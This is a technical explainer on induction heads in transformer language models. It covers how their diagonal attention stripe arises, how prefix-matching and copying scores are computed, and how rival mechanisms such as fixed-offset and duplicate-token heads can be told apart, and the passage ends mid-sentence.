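# Rival Mechanisms Behind Induction-Head Attention Patterns in Transformers

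## Induction heads and the diagonal stripe in their attention

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If the current token has appeared before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely as the next output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) described such heads in small attention-only transformers with two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that they account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. The evidence was causal in small attention-only models and mainly correlational in large models.

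On repeated text, an induction head produces a diagonal stripe in its attention matrix. Researchers often identify induction heads by this stripe, but other mechanisms can produce the same stripe or the same effect on the output.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer reads from it and adds a result to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

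Attention layers are the only layers that move information from one position to another. (Most models alternate them with MLP layers, which process each position on its own.) An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head does two things. It first decides where to attend. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* as

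$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information, the query, and $x_j$ is the residual stream at the position that supplies it, the key. The key can be any earlier position or the query's own. The learned matrix $W_{QK}$ turns the pair into a match score, $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's internal vectors, and the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The softmax exaggerates differences between scores. For example, a query at position 8 has eight keys. If one scores 6 points above the other seven, which tie, it gets a weight of $e^6/(e^6+7)$, or about 0.98. With a lead of 2 points, it would get about 0.51.

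The table of all the weights, one row per query and one column per key, is the attention pattern, and the part of the head that produces it is the QK circuit. The OV circuit is the part that decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

The head adds this output to the residual stream at position *i*. Every other component also adds its output to the stream, so the logits are a sum too, and one can calculate how much a single head adds to a single token's logit.

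A head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, is separable from its OV circuit, which determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, records its attention patterns, and runs it again with those patterns fixed. The output of the second run is then a linear function of the tokens. A head could therefore attend exactly where an induction head would without writing anything useful, or copy faithfully from the wrong position.

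### The two-part definition and the stripe

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens, chosen at random so that ordinary word associations don't help. The first is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The second is copying, in which the head's output raises the logit of the attended token. Prefix matching belongs to the QK circuit and copying to the OV circuit. The original wording of prefix matching, "previous tokens that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", literally describes the token before the earlier occurrence instead of the one after it. The gloss that follows gives the intended meaning, that the head attends to the token which induction would suggest comes next. Olsson and colleagues add that real heads show both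 properties imperfectly and to varying degrees.

Repeating the block "cup seven blue run if" once gives ten tokens. The period P, the length of the repeated block, is 5. At position 8, the current token is the second "blue". The first "blue" is at position 3 and "run" follows it at position 4, so position 4 is the induction target. The lag, query position minus key position, is 8 − 4 = 4.

| Query position | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Induction target | Lag |
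|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | cup | 1 | 2 (seven) | 4 |
| 7 | seven | 2 | 3 (blue) | 4 |
| 8 | blue | 3 | 4 (run) | 4 |
| 9 | run | 4 | 5 (if) | 4 |
| 10 | if | 5 | 6 (cup) | 4 |

The lag is the same in every row whenever no token occurs twice within the block. The earlier occurrence of the token at position *i* is then at *i* − P and its follower is at *i* − P + 1, so the lag is P − 1. In a table with queries as rows and keys as columns, cells with a constant lag lie on a diagonal, which is the induction stripe.

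In the first copy there is nothing to match yet. In that case, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to the first token, a special start marker, and did nothing. The full attention pattern therefore has a vertical bar in the upper rows and a diagonal in the lower ones. With a third copy of the block, each token in that copy has two earlier occurrences, so prefix matching alone permits a second diagonal at lag 2P − 1.

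*Talking Heads* (2024) describes duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "A" in "A B A" to the first. In the running example, such a head attends from position 8 to position 3, a lag of 5. Its stripe is parallel to the induction stripe and one cell away, so the two are easy to confuse in a plot of several hundred tokens.

### The two-head circuit

To attend from the second "blue" to "run", a head needs the information that "run" came after a "blue". The embedding of "run" doesn't contain that information, so an earlier head has to add it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides this process into five computations, which go as follows in the running example.

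1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back. At position 4 it attends to position 3, "blue".
2. Its OV circuit writes the identity of "blue" into the residual stream at position 4. The vector there now carries both "run" and "the token before was blue", in largely separate directions.
3. The induction head, in a later layer, takes its query at position 8 from the current token, "blue". It takes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and its values, the material it will copy, from the tokens themselves.
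4. The query for "blue" matches the key at position 4, so the softmax puts most of the weight there.
5. The OV circuit copies "run" from position 4 into position 8, which raises the logit of "run".

The matching step comes down to one term in the score. Write $e(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$, and leave aside positions, scaling and anything the earlier head wrote at the query. After the previous-token head has acted, the vector at position *j* is $e(t_j) + e(t_{j-1})W_{OV}^{prev}$. The induction head's score is then

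$$e(t_i)\,W_{QK}\,e(t_j)^{\top} \;+\; e(t_i)\,W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{prev})^{\top}e(t_{j-1})^{\top}$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at the key position. The second compares the current token with the token *before* the key position. In an induction head, the second term dominates and is large when the two tokens it compares are the same. The identity of "run" has almost no effect on how much the head attends to it and matters only afterwards, in the OV circuit.

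Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, meaning that a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head wrote. In Q-composition, the later head's queries depend on it instead. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) lists V-composition alongside these two, in which the earlier head's output passes through the later head's values. V-composition changes what the later head moves but not where it attends, so only K- and Q-composition affect the stripe. Induction can use either K- or Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a K-composition circuit with a previous-token head and a Q-composition circuit with a duplicate-token head, and the later head attends to the same place in both.

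Elhage and colleagues tested for the standard circuit in the weights of one two-layer model. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, so they computed eigenvalues for the matching term and the OV circuit of every head. For all the induction heads, both sets were almost entirely positive. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. A later correction to the paper explained that a software bug had hidden some of the composition in that model. The corrected figure showed that two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens rather than only the previous one.

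*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) later found the same division of labour in transformers trained on a synthetic matching task, with previous-token heads in the lower layer attending along the diagonal one step back and induction heads in the layer above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the mechanism behind induction behaviour becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs. A stripe in a large model is therefore not enough to show that these two heads alone produced it.

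### Why one attention layer falls short

In the first layer, the key at a position depends only on the token there and the position's number, so it carries no information about the neighbouring token. Swapping "seven" and "blue" in the first copy of the example gives "cup blue seven run if cup seven blue" and changes the correct continuation from "run" to "seven". But position 8 still holds "blue" and position 4 still holds "run", so a first-layer head gives that pair the same score as before. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A in the pattern A, B, …, A share no information at the start, and one layer has to create the link before another can use it.

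Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a formal version of this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that follows the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there is none. Their proof splits the input between two people. Alice holds a string of *k* bits, and Bob holds the position of the one bit he wants. They interleave their symbols into a sequence of length 2*k* + 1 ending in a question mark, and Bob puts the only other question mark just before the bit he wants. The correct output at the last position is then that bit.

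In a single attention layer, Alice's symbols affect the last position only through a weighted average and a total weight, and neither depends on where Bob put his mark. She can send him both quantities for each head, rounded, in a message whose length is proportional to *hmp*, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision. But Bob needs a message of at least *k* bits to be able to recover any bit he chooses, so *hmp* must grow in proportion to the length of the input. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

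The theorem concerns how model size must grow with context length, and it rules out less at ordinary sizes than its title suggests. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer and a dimension of 768. The product is 9,216, which exceeds their context of 8,192 tokens even before multiplying by the precision. The case against one-layer induction in such models rests on the argument about keys and on Elhage and colleagues' observation that their one-layer models developed no induction heads. Both apply only to the ordinary architecture, since one layer is enough if the designer builds the previous token into each position's embedding or key.

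### Several mechanisms, one stripe

The two-part definition describes a head's behaviour and does not require any particular mechanism. Olsson and colleagues chose it because weights become much harder to analyse once a model has MLP layers. A head that always attends four positions back and copies what it finds there would satisfy both parts on the running example, where the period is 5. It would attend to every induction target and raise the right logit each time, without ever comparing two tokens.

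Many studies check only part of the definition of an induction head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses attention alone, counting a head as an induction head if its average attention to the induction targets exceeds 0.3. With sequences of 128 tokens, it finds 4 such heads in models with a built-in copying module and 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and concludes that the module reduces the number of induction heads the model has to learn.

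*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an argument for identifying induction heads by their attention alone. It cites a pruning experiment in which copying ability was spread across nearly all heads, and infers that a copying score separates induction heads poorly while a high prefix-matching score identifies them robustly. Elhage and colleagues also found widespread copying in 2021, in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model, though that model had no induction heads. Widespread copying makes a copying score a weak filter, but it doesn't show that attention is a sufficient one. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces model components back to the training examples that shaped them, replaced its probe of the whole head with one that measured only prefix matching, and the narrower probe was worse at finding the examples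 that promote induction.

Suppose the attention pattern on the running example has a stripe at lag 4, and the model predicts "run". Besides the standard circuit, five mechanisms could cause all or part of this.

| Mechanism | At the second "blue" | Relation to induction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | The head attends four positions back, whatever the tokens are. | Imitates the pattern |
| n-gram statistics | The model favours "run" because "run" often follows "blue", in its training text or in the context so far. | Learned statistics imitate the copying, and on ordinary prose sometimes the pattern; counts from the context are close to a variant |
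| Frequency-driven copying | The model favours words that have occurred often in the context, whatever came before them. | Imitates only the copying |
| Pointer arithmetic | An earlier head fetches the position of the first "blue", and the later head attends one step forward from it. | Variant |
| Matching on meaning | The head attends to what followed a word similar to "blue". | Variant |

The previous-token head is itself a fixed-offset head, with an offset of one. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can in principle select any relative offset by rotating the positional part of its queries against its keys. But they also report that they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. That makes an offset of exactly P − 1 somewhat unlikely in a model trained on ordinary text, where it has no benefit. Regularly spaced training data make it more likely.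 *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which the position of the second trigger token reveals the position of the answer, so a model can reach perfect training accuracy by position alone. Whether the model learned this positional shortcut or an induction head depended on how varied the distances in its training data were.

A model can use learned n-gram statistics without attending to earlier text. The direct path from a token's embedding to the logits can store which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". A model that has stored "run" as a likely successor to "blue" will favour "run" as much on the first copy as on the second. Heads can use learned statistics too. In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, copying heads attended back only to tokens that could plausibly come next. In ordinary prose, the plausible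 token is often the one that followed the current token last time, so such a head can put weight on the induction target. One of their examples looks very much like induction. When the name "Ralph" is split into "R" and "alph", some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph". A single head can also combine these behaviours. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) classified the tokens on which each head of a small language model acts, using categories that included induction patterns, n-grams and n-grams with gaps.

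*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers to predict sequences whose statistics they had to infer from the context. The models went through plateaus that correspond to single-token frequencies, then pairs, then triples. A model on the pairs plateau predicts whatever has tended to follow the current token so far. If that token has occurred only once before, induction makes the same prediction. A model on the single-token plateau does frequency-driven copying. At position 8 of the running example, "cup", "seven" and "blue" have each occurred twice and "run" only once, so such a model would rank "run" below all three. It would still rank "run" above any word that has not appeared, and a crude test of copying could count that as a success.

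Unlike these rivals, pointer arithmetic and matching on meaning look up an earlier occurrence and copy its successor. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, a 2019 language model, where the lookup uses Q-composition and positions. Its stripe has the same lag as the standard circuit's, so the pattern alone is not enough to distinguish them.

If a head matches on meaning, the two tokens need not be identical. Olsson and colleagues found heads that meet the literal definition on random tokens and also match words across languages in translated text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words of several tokens, which it calls concept induction heads. On an exact repetition, a head that matches on meaning should produce the ordinary stripe, because a word is always similar to itself.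 The difference would appear only if the second copy used synonyms, as in "mug eight azure", and the head still attended from "azure" to "run".

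## Measuring the stripe on repeated random tokens

Researchers measure an induction stripe by repeating a block of random tokens, recording each head's attention pattern, and averaging the weights on the cells where the stripe should be. This average is the head's prefix-matching score.

### The prefix-matching score

With two copies of the block, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw P different tokens at random, leaving out the most and least common ones in the vocabulary.
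2. Write the block twice and put the model's start token in front. If the start token is at position 0, the first copy fills positions 1 to P and the second copy fills positions P + 1 to 2P.
3. Run the model and save the attention pattern of every head.
4. At each position in the second copy, read the weight at lag P − 1.
5. Average those P weights. Then do the same with new random blocks and average the results.

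For one block, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=P+1}^{2P} a_{i,\;i-(P-1)}$$

The tokens in step 1 should all be different because a token that occurs twice in the block has two followers, only one of which is on the stripe. Drawing 50 tokens independently from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a repeat in about one block in 40.

A head that puts all its weight on the induction target throughout the second copy scores 1. For a baseline, take a head that ignores the tokens and spreads its attention evenly. At position *i* it can attend to *i* + 1 positions, including the start token and position *i* itself, so each gets a weight of 1/(*i* + 1). With P = 50, its score is

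$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\frac{1}{i+1} \approx 0.014$$

A score well above 0.014 rules out uniform attention but few other explanations. For example, a head that attended equally to the 20 positions from 31 to 50 back would score 0.05, about 3.6 times the baseline, without comparing any tokens.

Step 4 is easy to get slightly wrong in code by averaging the whole diagonal at lag P − 1. That diagonal has P + 2 cells, and two of them belong to the first copy. In one of those two, the key is the start token. With P = 50, a head that always attends to the start token would then score 1/52, or about 0.019, which is above the baseline, instead of its true score of 0.

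Olsson and colleagues report that without the start token, some heads that did prefix matching on real data got unusually low scores on the test sequences. They don't explain why, but induction heads with nothing to match often attend to the first token, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also found, and a random token in that position may not work as well as a default target.

Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, because an ideal head doesn't always score 1. Olsson and colleagues use blocks of 25 tokens, four copies and ten examples, and average over every cell that prefix matching predicts. A token has one such cell in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. That makes six cells for each token in the block, spread over three rows, and the weights in a row can't add up to more than 1. If one takes their description literally, the highest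 possible average is therefore 3/6, or 0.5. (Adding up the cells in each row before averaging would bring the maximum back to 1.)

The formula in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* has a similar problem when the sequence contains two copies. It divides the attention on the induction targets by all the attention in the table. Only 100 of the 201 positions, those in the second copy, have a target, so an ideal head would score about 0.5, although the paper gives the ideal score as 1. A cut-off such as the 0.3 in *Copy-Paste Language Models* would be much stricter on these scales than on the one above.

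Some studies rank heads instead of using a cut-off. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeats blocks of 50 tokens four times, averages over five draws, and takes the heads with the highest scores. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 3% is 31 heads. The ranking returns 31 heads whether or not they all have a clear stripe, so the scores are worth checking too. Olsson and colleagues found a sharper distribution of scores in their small models than in their large ones.

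### The copying score

The prefix-matching score covers only the QK circuit. To measure copying, the other half of the definition, Olsson and colleagues take a sequence of 25 random tokens and convert what the head adds to the residual stream directly into logits. They subtract the mean, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and set negative values to zero so that only increases count. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase across all tokens in the sample. They give the range of this ratio as 0 to 0.5 and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

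As they describe it, this sequence contains no repetition, so an induction head has nothing to match, and the test measures what the head copies from whichever tokens it attends to. They also left out the start token here by mistake, and write that including it would have been better.

The repeated block itself provides a more direct test of whether a particular stripe comes with copying. Olsson and colleagues do something similar when they display individual heads. They multiply the value vector at each position by its attention weight and calculate how much the result adds to the logit of the corresponding token. In the second copy, the relevant number is how much the head adds to the logit of the token at lag P − 1.

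One can also score copying from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. *Linking In-context Learning* takes this score from Elhage and colleagues. It multiplies the matrices along the path from a token's embedding, through the head's OV circuit, to the logits. The result is one large matrix that contains the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every token. If its eigenvalues are $\lambda_k$, then

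$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. A positive score therefore means the head raises an attended token's logit on average over the vocabulary. The score is 1 if no eigenvalue is negative.

It can still be wrong about individual tokens, as an example with a vocabulary of two shows. Suppose that attending to token A raises A's logit by 4 and lowers B's by 6, while attending to B lowers B's own logit by 1 and raises A's by 1. The matrix is

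$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ -6 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But the head makes B less likely whenever it attends to B.

Olsson and colleagues found that their copying test correlates well with the eigenvalue measure, though they checked this only in small attention-only models. The eigenvalue measure leaves out everything that MLPs and other heads do to the residual stream between the embedding and the head. In a large model, it is therefore safer to measure the head's effect on the logits in a real run.

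### What random tokens rule out

Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude simple copying heads, the ones that attend to any earlier token that would plausibly come next.

In a replication published with their paper, Tom Lieberum ran public models on a long passage from *Harry Potter* in which the first paragraph occurs twice. In one head of GPT-2 XL, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that followed it in the first. This may well be induction, but "Dursley" is a plausible word after "Mrs.", so a head could attend from "Mrs." to "Dursley" without having found the earlier "Mrs."

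In a random block, the token after "cup" is no more plausible there than any other token, so a head that attends by plausibility has no basis for picking it out. This is mainly because the order is random, and the choice of tokens matters less. *Linking In-context Learning* builds its blocks from the 100 most common English tokens, many of which have strong associations. But even a head that always attends from "of" to "the" would almost always miss the induction target, because "the" comes straight after "of" in only about 1% of random orderings of 100 tokens. Leaving out common tokens, as Olsson and colleagues do, removes some of the remaining noise.

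### What random tokens leave in place

A head that always attends P − 1 tokens back still gets a perfect score, and detecting it requires varying the period. Very short blocks make this worse. With P = 2, the induction target is the previous token, so every previous-token head would look like an induction head.

Pointer arithmetic and matching on meaning also pass the test, because the score depends only on where the attention ends up.

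The score can also be too low for heads that match more loosely. Work on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that early induction heads often copy literally, while middle-layer heads do fuzzier forms of induction. The induction score was still useful in that work, but it did not track the fuzzier forms because it only counts matches between identical tokens.

Repeated random tokens may also change what a head does. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a blog post, points out that induction is one of the few useful ways to predict the next token on such sequences. Its author suspects that some heads do complicated things with context on ordinary text and fall back on induction when there are no other patterns to use. A high score would then be accurate for the test sequence but misleading about what the head normally does.

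The best evidence for this in the post comes from GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Four heads that matter for the task are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four count as induction heads by the behavioural definition. But these scores don't distinguish the two groups that earlier research had sorted the heads into. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 (layer 9, heads 6 and 9) are "name movers", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 are "induction heads" whose output the name movers use later in the sequence, through a third group of heads.

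A low score is not conclusive either. In a comment, the post's author describes an experiment that replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the distant context but had low induction scores. It was unclear whether these heads were performing some kind of induction that appears only on natural text.

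### The neighbouring stripe at lag P

Duplicate-token heads make a stripe at lag P, and this is the stripe most easily mistaken for induction. With P = 100, for example, a duplicate-token head at position 130 attends to position 30, where the same token occurs, while an induction head attends to position 31.

| Key position | What is there | Lag | Position relative to the earlier occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
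| 29 | The token before the earlier occurrence | 101 (P + 1) | −1 |
| 30 | The earlier occurrence (duplicate-token heads) | 100 (P) | 0 |
| 31 | The induction target | 99 (P − 1) | +1 |
| 32 | The token after the target | 98 (P − 2) | +2 |

Even published descriptions mix these rows up. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons* first defines its score as attention to tokens identical to the next token, which is lag P − 1. But it then describes calculating the score from each token's attention to its own previous occurrence, which is lag P. If the code followed the second description, the study would have selected duplicate-token heads.

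Olsson and colleagues repeat the slip in their definition when they describe the test. Read literally, the tokens that "preceded the same token in earlier repeats" are at lag P + 1. Until September 2022, the definition correctly referred to the tokens that "were preceded by the current token", and the change log suggests that an attempted correction reversed it. Reimplementations of the score should use P − 1.

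The simplest safeguard is to average the attention at several neighbouring lags and see where it peaks. This is more reliable than looking at a plot, and it also catches errors in the code, since a head with a sharp peak at lag P is either a duplicate-token head or an induction head measured with an indexing mistake. The start token can't cause such a shift, because it moves the query and the key by the same amount. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, has a module called `transformer_lens.head_detector` with separate templates for previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, so one can score the same head against all three.

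*Linking In-context Learning* gives this kind of profile for L5H1 (layer 5, head 1), the head with the highest induction score in GPT-2 small. It shows the usual pattern, with most of its attention on the start token in the first copy and a clear induction stripe in the second.

The profile averages the pre-softmax attention scores by position relative to the earlier occurrence, as in the last column of the table. Positions within two steps of the earlier occurrence score higher on average than those four or more steps away, and positions after it score higher than positions before it. L5H1 therefore gives somewhat higher scores to the whole neighbourhood of the match. Its stripe can still look narrow because the softmax exaggerates the differences between scores.

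The study compares these profiles with human memory. When people recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow one word with another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The study fits a psychological model of this behaviour, called contextual maintenance and retrieval, to the heads' profiles. Across 12 language models, the average error for the top 20 induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters.

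However, the psychological model also fits a duplicate-token head well, even though that head's profile peaks at 0 instead of +1. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a head performs induction, and one still has to check where the profile peaks.

### Both kinds of head in repetitive text

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) studied why language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. They looked for both kinds of head using text that the models had written. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts with such repetition and looked for neurons in the MLP layers that became more active once it began.

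They also classified the attention heads of Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They counted a head as an induction head if its total attention to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token was above 0.5, and as a "self-finding" head (another name for a duplicate-token head) if its total attention to the earlier copies themselves was above 0.5. In their example sequence, "a b c d e c d e c d e", an induction head at the final "e" attends to a "c" that followed an earlier "e", and a self-finding head attends to an earlier "e".

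The threshold of 0.5 prevents a head from falling into both categories, since its attention weights sum to 1 and it can't give more than half of its attention to each set of tokens. But a head with 0.45 on each set would count as neither.

Hiraoka and Inui plot the number of heads in each layer but do not give totals. In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18, and the repetition neurons in the last layer. The neurons still share two peaks with the induction heads, one of which is also a peak for self-finding heads. In Pythia and LLaMA, the neurons' peaks don't match those of the induction heads well, but some of the early ones coincide with peaks of self-finding heads.

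These counts are not equivalent to counts on random tokens. The repeated phrases are ordinary English, such as "I'm not sure if it's the right one for me", so a head that attends to plausible successors could be mistaken for an induction head. But the phrases vary in length, which makes it hard for a head with a single fixed offset to be mistaken for one on many texts.

When Hiraoka and Inui switched off the neurons, the number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. A model's tendency to repeat itself therefore does not measure what its induction heads are doing.

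## Testing for a fixed positional offset

A head that always attends P − 1 positions back gets a perfect prefix-matching score on a block repeated with period P. Distinguishing this fixed-offset head from an induction head requires test sequences in which the correct lag changes.

### How a head attends by position

GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. If $p_i$ is the vector for position *i*, the match score between positions *i* and *j* contains the term $p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^{\top}$, which doesn't depend on the tokens. A head attends *k* positions back if this term is largest at *j* = *i* − *k* and outweighs the rest of the score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, 4.11 and 2.2, by averaging each head's attention to the previous position on random tokens.

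Many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane has its own speed of rotation, $\theta_l$. The score depends on the angle between the query's arrows and the key's, so the absolute positions cancel and only the lag remains. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, write it as

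$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

The amplitudes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ come from the query and the key before rotation. In an induction head they vary with the tokens. In the fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues examined, the queries and keys were nearly the same for every token, so the amplitudes and phases were almost constant and the score depended only on the lag.

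One plane is rarely enough to pick out a single position. Suppose the head should attend four tokens back. A plane that turns 0.1 radians per token gives lag 5 a cosine of 0.995, almost the same as the 1 it gives lag 4. A plane that turns 1 radian per token gives lag 5 only 0.54, but it gives lag 10 a cosine of 0.96 because it has turned almost full circle from lag 4. The head has to combine several speeds so that the cosines are all high only at the right lag. When Cheng and colleagues switched off some of the fastest rotations, attention on the stripe fell more than when they switched off medium or slow ones.

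On long natural texts, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had heads whose average attention at a single lag below 5 was at least 0.1. At lags above 1,000, the averages were only around 0.001, a few times what uniform attention would give in texts of that length. A block of 50 tokens, with its targets at lag 49, is therefore safer than a very short one. The running example has its targets at lag 4, where fixed-offset heads are common.

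These heads' short-range stripes persisted on prompts of 6,000 random tokens, with mostly similar or higher scores. The same measurement is an easy control for a suspected induction head. On a prompt of 2P distinct random tokens, an induction head has no earlier match to attend to, so any stripe that remains at lag P − 1 is positional.

The strength of a positional stripe can also depend on the positional encoding. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) proves for a simplified transformer that relative encodings, which represent only the distance between tokens, lead to equally strong previous-token attention at every position. With absolute encodings, the strength at a position also depends on how often the relevant token appeared there in training. Moving the repeated block around in the context is therefore worthwhile in a model with absolute encodings, such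 as GPT-2.

### Three ways to build the test sequence

On the running example, a head with a fixed offset of 4 differs from an ideal induction head in only one cell, in the first copy. At "if" (position 5), the fixed-offset head attends to "cup" (position 1), while the induction head has nothing to match. The prefix-matching score excludes this cell, so it doesn't distinguish the two heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* uses more copies, but this doesn't distinguish them either, because an offset of P − 1 leads to a correct target in every repeat.

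One can vary the lag between sequences or within a sequence.

| Design | Example | Correct lag | Head with one fixed lag | Model that infers the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant period | "cup seven blue run if cup seven blue run if" | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| Period varies between sequences | The same, then "cup seven blue cup seven blue" as a separate sequence | 4 in one, 2 in the other | Fails | Passes |
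| Segments reordered within a sequence | "cup seven blue run if blue run cup seven" | 2, then 6 | Fails | Fails |

Varying the period between sequences reveals a fixed-offset head, because the head misses the induction target when the period changes. At the second "blue" of the shorter sequence, a head with an offset of 4 attends to "seven" at position 2, while the induction target is "cup" at position 4. But the lag is still constant within each sequence, so a model could detect the period and then copy at that distance without looking up each token.

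### What a varying period rules out

In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single lag predicts repeated tokens. Their sequences are 128 tokens long, with a vocabulary of 128. Each contains a random block of 24 to 48 tokens that starts at a random place and occurs twice. The block's length and starting place vary between sequences, so neither a fixed lag nor a fixed position is enough to find the token to copy. They calculated how often simple copying rules would predict the next token in the second copy.

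| Copying rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single lag, constant period | 1.000 |
| Best single lag, random period | 0.065 |
| True period of each sequence, random period | 1.000 |
| Uniform guessing | 0.0078 |

The value of 0.065 is about eight times chance, mostly because the chosen lag is right in some sequences. A rule that assumes the longest of the 25 possible block lengths is right for 48 of every 900 tokens to be predicted, or 5.3%, and chance matches in the other sequences add a little under one percentage point. A wider range of block lengths would bring the figure closer to chance.

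A rule that copies at the true period scores 1.000 even when the period is random. The rule receives the period in advance, so this isn't evidence that any model infers the period. But a model able to infer it could solve the task perfectly without matching each token.

The accuracy of the trained models leaves this possibility open. Maitra and colleagues drew the tokens in each block with replacement, so some tokens occur twice with different followers. In a block of 36, about a quarter of the tokens have a duplicate. A head that matched only the current token, and chose at random among its occurrences in the first copy, would be right about 87% of the time. The ordinary transformers in the study, with 2 to 16 layers, reached 99.1% to 99.5%. They must have used something besides the current token, possibly the tokens before it or the period.

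Maitra and colleagues used a probe and an ablation to identify the mechanism, because a fixed-offset head can also produce high attention at the induction lag. The probe was a linear readout trained to predict the next token from the residual stream after each layer. They fitted it on some batches of data and scored it on others. After the first layer of the ordinary models, it scored 0.0086, barely above chance. A first-layer head that copied at the best single lag could have raised this to about 0.065, so the copying must happen later. On the batches used for fitting, the probe scored 0.0398, or five times chance, which would have looked like a weak positional shortcut.

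The ablation used models with a modified attention layer that mixes information about the previous token into each query and key, so a single layer can match tokens without relying on an earlier head. With the modification at moderate or high strength, the probe scored 0.760 on average after the first layer. Switching the modification off in the first layer alone lowered the model's accuracy by 0.81 to 0.88, depending on the number of layers. Switching it off in every layer lowered accuracy by 0.86 to 0.90, and switching it off in the last layer lowered it by at most 0.02.

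A rule that copies by position does not use the previous token's identity, so such a large loss points to matching. However, Maitra and colleagues note that changing the first layer also changes the input to every later layer, which could cause part of the loss. In an ordinary transformer, the corresponding check is to remove the previous-token head.

### Models that infer the period

In an informal experiment published online in June 2026, the author trained small transformers on sequences made of one repeated block. The block length varied from 16 to 48 tokens between sequences, and the vocabulary had 256 tokens. A two-layer model learned induction. An ordinary one-layer model with two heads did not, but its loss still fell from about 5.7 to about 2.8. Both of its heads spread their attention over a broad band of positions roughly one block length back, and its induction score stayed near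 0.06.

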